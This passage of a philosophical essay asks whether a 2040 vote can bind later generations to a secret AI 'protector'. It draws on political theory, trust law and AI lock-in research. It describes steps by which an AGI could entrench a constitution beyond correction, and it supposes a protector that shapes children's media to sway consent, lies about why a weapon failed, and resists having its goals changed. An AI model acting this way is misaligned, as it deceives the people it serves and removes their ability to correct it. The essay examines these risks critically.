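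Burke is no more helpful, even though his partnership includes people who can never speak to one another. He wanted the living to cherish old institutions because they had grown up with them, and Maja cannot feel any attachment to this one. Rubenfeld's argument fails for a related reason. None of the people in Maja's country know of the commitment, so the protector is keeping it and the country is not.

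Holmes's argument about grandchildren applies to Maja. The voters of 2040 may have stopped her parents' generation from starting a war that would have prevented her birth, which is a good reason for them to have wanted some lasting protection. But it does not show that Maja is governing herself with the rules she has inherited, since she cannot use a rule that nobody has told her about. Her parliament might vote to build a weapon that the mandate forbids, and the prototypes might fail for thirty years. Parliament would think the problem was technical, so it would dismiss the engineers, raise taxes and try again. A German parliament in the same position would get a judgment explaining which article prohibited the weapon, and could argue about it.

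None of this means the protector was wrong to stop the war. But if it may do such things to Maja, something other than the 2040 vote must give it permission.

### Telling each generation at eighteen

The country could instead tell everyone about the mandate when they turn 18. Maja would receive the text of the ballot, the result and an explanation that there may or may not be a protector. This would reveal no more than the original vote did. Keeping the mandate secret from children would be pointless, since many of them would hear about it from an older brother or sister.

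Paine and Madison's arguments require that she have a chance to object, and informing her gives her one, provided that her objection can have some effect. The country could go further and ask for her express assent. Madison thought that without tacit assent, a country would need either express assent or to pass every law again. But the protector cannot leave her out if she refuses, so her answer works as a vote on whether everyone should keep the mandate.

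An electoral office could keep a running count of these answers and end the mandate if approval among living adults fell below half. In the population where everyone dies at 80, if 60 percent of the original voters approved, 40 percent of each new age group approves, and nobody changes their mind, total approval falls by about a third of a percentage point a year and reaches 50 percent after 31 years. If only 30 percent of newcomers approve, it takes about 21 years. Newcomers would still live for decades under an arrangement most of them rejected, so the country might also let recent age groups call an early vote.

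The count would mean little if the protector could influence the answers, and the protector would have eighteen years to shape each child's schoolbooks, films and news. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that future rulers may be able to design the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps even those of human children. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need to watch them. A protector could do something milder, such as ensuring that stories about guardians always ended happily. A ban on interfering in elections would therefore also have to cover what children learn about protectors.

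### A duty to serve without a right to rule

The voters of 2040 can give the protector duties towards Maja even if they cannot give it authority over her. Similarly, when a grandmother leaves money in trust for an unborn grandchild, the bank that manages it must act in the grandchild's interest. The bank has this duty without the grandchild's consent, but it has no authority to choose her school or tell her whom to marry.

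Jefferson's word "usufruct" already suggests this, because someone with the use of an orchard may eat the apples but should not cut down the trees. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* finds that the American founders largely shared the belief that the earth belongs, in some sense, to humankind as a whole. Madison ended his letter by saying he would like Jefferson's principle adopted as a "salutary curb" on unjust burdens the living might impose on their successors.

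If the protector has only duties to Maja, whether it needs her permission depends on the act. It needs none to deflect an asteroid, just as a stranger needs none to pull her out of a river. It would need permission to read her messages, rig an election she votes in or lie to her about why the weapon failed, and she has not given any. Stopping a war is a less clear case. If her country is about to attack a neighbour, the protector can appeal to the neighbour's right not to be attacked, which does not depend on what anyone voted for in 2040. But if her country is defending itself, the protector would be overruling a decision that belongs to her and her fellow citizens.

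Trust law also shows how much secrecy can accompany such a duty. In England, trustees generally have to tell an adult beneficiary that she has an interest in the trust, and the beneficiaries can end it if they are all adults, mentally capable and together entitled to all the property. Delaware, however, allows the person who sets up a trust to keep a beneficiary from learning about it for a period. Wealthy parents use these "silent trusts" because they fear that children who expect a fortune will not work. Their motive is similar to the Protector God's wish to preserve people's sense of running their own lives.

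Delaware allows the silence only for a period, though, and during that time someone else can represent the beneficiary and receive information for her. The trust also holds only money. A daughter who learns about it at thirty may resent her parents' opinion of her, but they have not read her diary or fixed her examinations. Even the most permissive comparison therefore suggests that a protector that outlived its voters should eventually reveal itself to the people it serves, or at least answer to someone acting for them.

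### Why a mandate might never lapse by itself

Old laws usually depend on living people to enforce them. Officials retire, judges reinterpret the wording, and people stop enforcing rules that nobody cares about. This gives each generation some freedom even from laws it has not repealed. A protector that enforced its own mandate would remove that freedom.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. They call a feature of society locked in once something has greatly reduced the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. *Persistent Path-Dependence* summarizes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution:

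1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI enough power to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and having them prevent anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

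MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Madison thought that living people would keep old laws in force by not objecting to them, but this system would keep a law in force even if they objected.

A temporary mandate can still lead to lock-in. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to make itself secure for another 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. In the population where everyone dies at 80, those three steps last 70 years, which is eight years longer than it takes for every original voter to die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that the constitution of a world government could last for an extremely long time because no rival states would put pressure on it. A protector of all humanity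 would have no outside rivals either.

It is uncertain whether anyone could make an AI keep the same aims for so long. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that its AI systems will not help it trample on them. A guarantee about one system would give little assurance if that system could help build a successor without the guarantee. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor unless that successor would refuse in the same way. The paper expresses doubt that developers, who already struggle to steer AI behaviour reliably, could make this last through many generations of systems. It also notes that the guarantee would deliberately suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which they usually want to keep in case something goes wrong.

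Maja could therefore lose whether or not the protector's aims change. If they drift, she lives under a protector that nobody authorized, and if they stay as they were in 2040, she lives with the voters' mistakes, which nobody can correct.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a compromise for the written principles that govern a country's own AI model. Commitments to human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while the public would keep revising the working rules. The paper argues that a constitution cannot do its job if it is too fluid, and comes to misrepresent its society if it is too rigid. A protector's fixed commitments could include accepting dismissal and staying out of elections. The public could revise the working rules only if it knew they existed.

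MacAskill cites Jefferson's 19 years in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) and recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorize them. He suggests that the period could be measured in computation instead of years, which would suit a protector that thinks thousands of times faster than the people it guards. He gives Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as an example of a temporary arrangement that worked. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries joined the United States partly because the first terms were not final.

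There is also a case for binding successors early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Moorhouse, argues that some good bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose two great powers each have an even chance of gaining control of nearly everything. Both may prefer a guaranteed half, but once one of them is clearly winning, it has no reason to share. If they have not agreed by then, their descendants lose a more balanced world that only the earlier generation could have arranged. A protector might enforce such a bargain, but each side would want to inspect the protector first, so it would be poorly suited to staying hidden.

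Moorhouse suggests safeguards, such as a limit on how much of the future anyone can sign away, or a clause that cancels the deal if a later AI, chosen by an agreed method, judges it badly conceived. He also warns that when a time-limited deal comes up for renegotiation, whichever side has grown stronger can demand better terms. Maja's generation would be renegotiating with a superintelligence that had spent half a century learning how their country works. The voters of 2040 would have had much more bargaining power, because nobody had switched it on yet.
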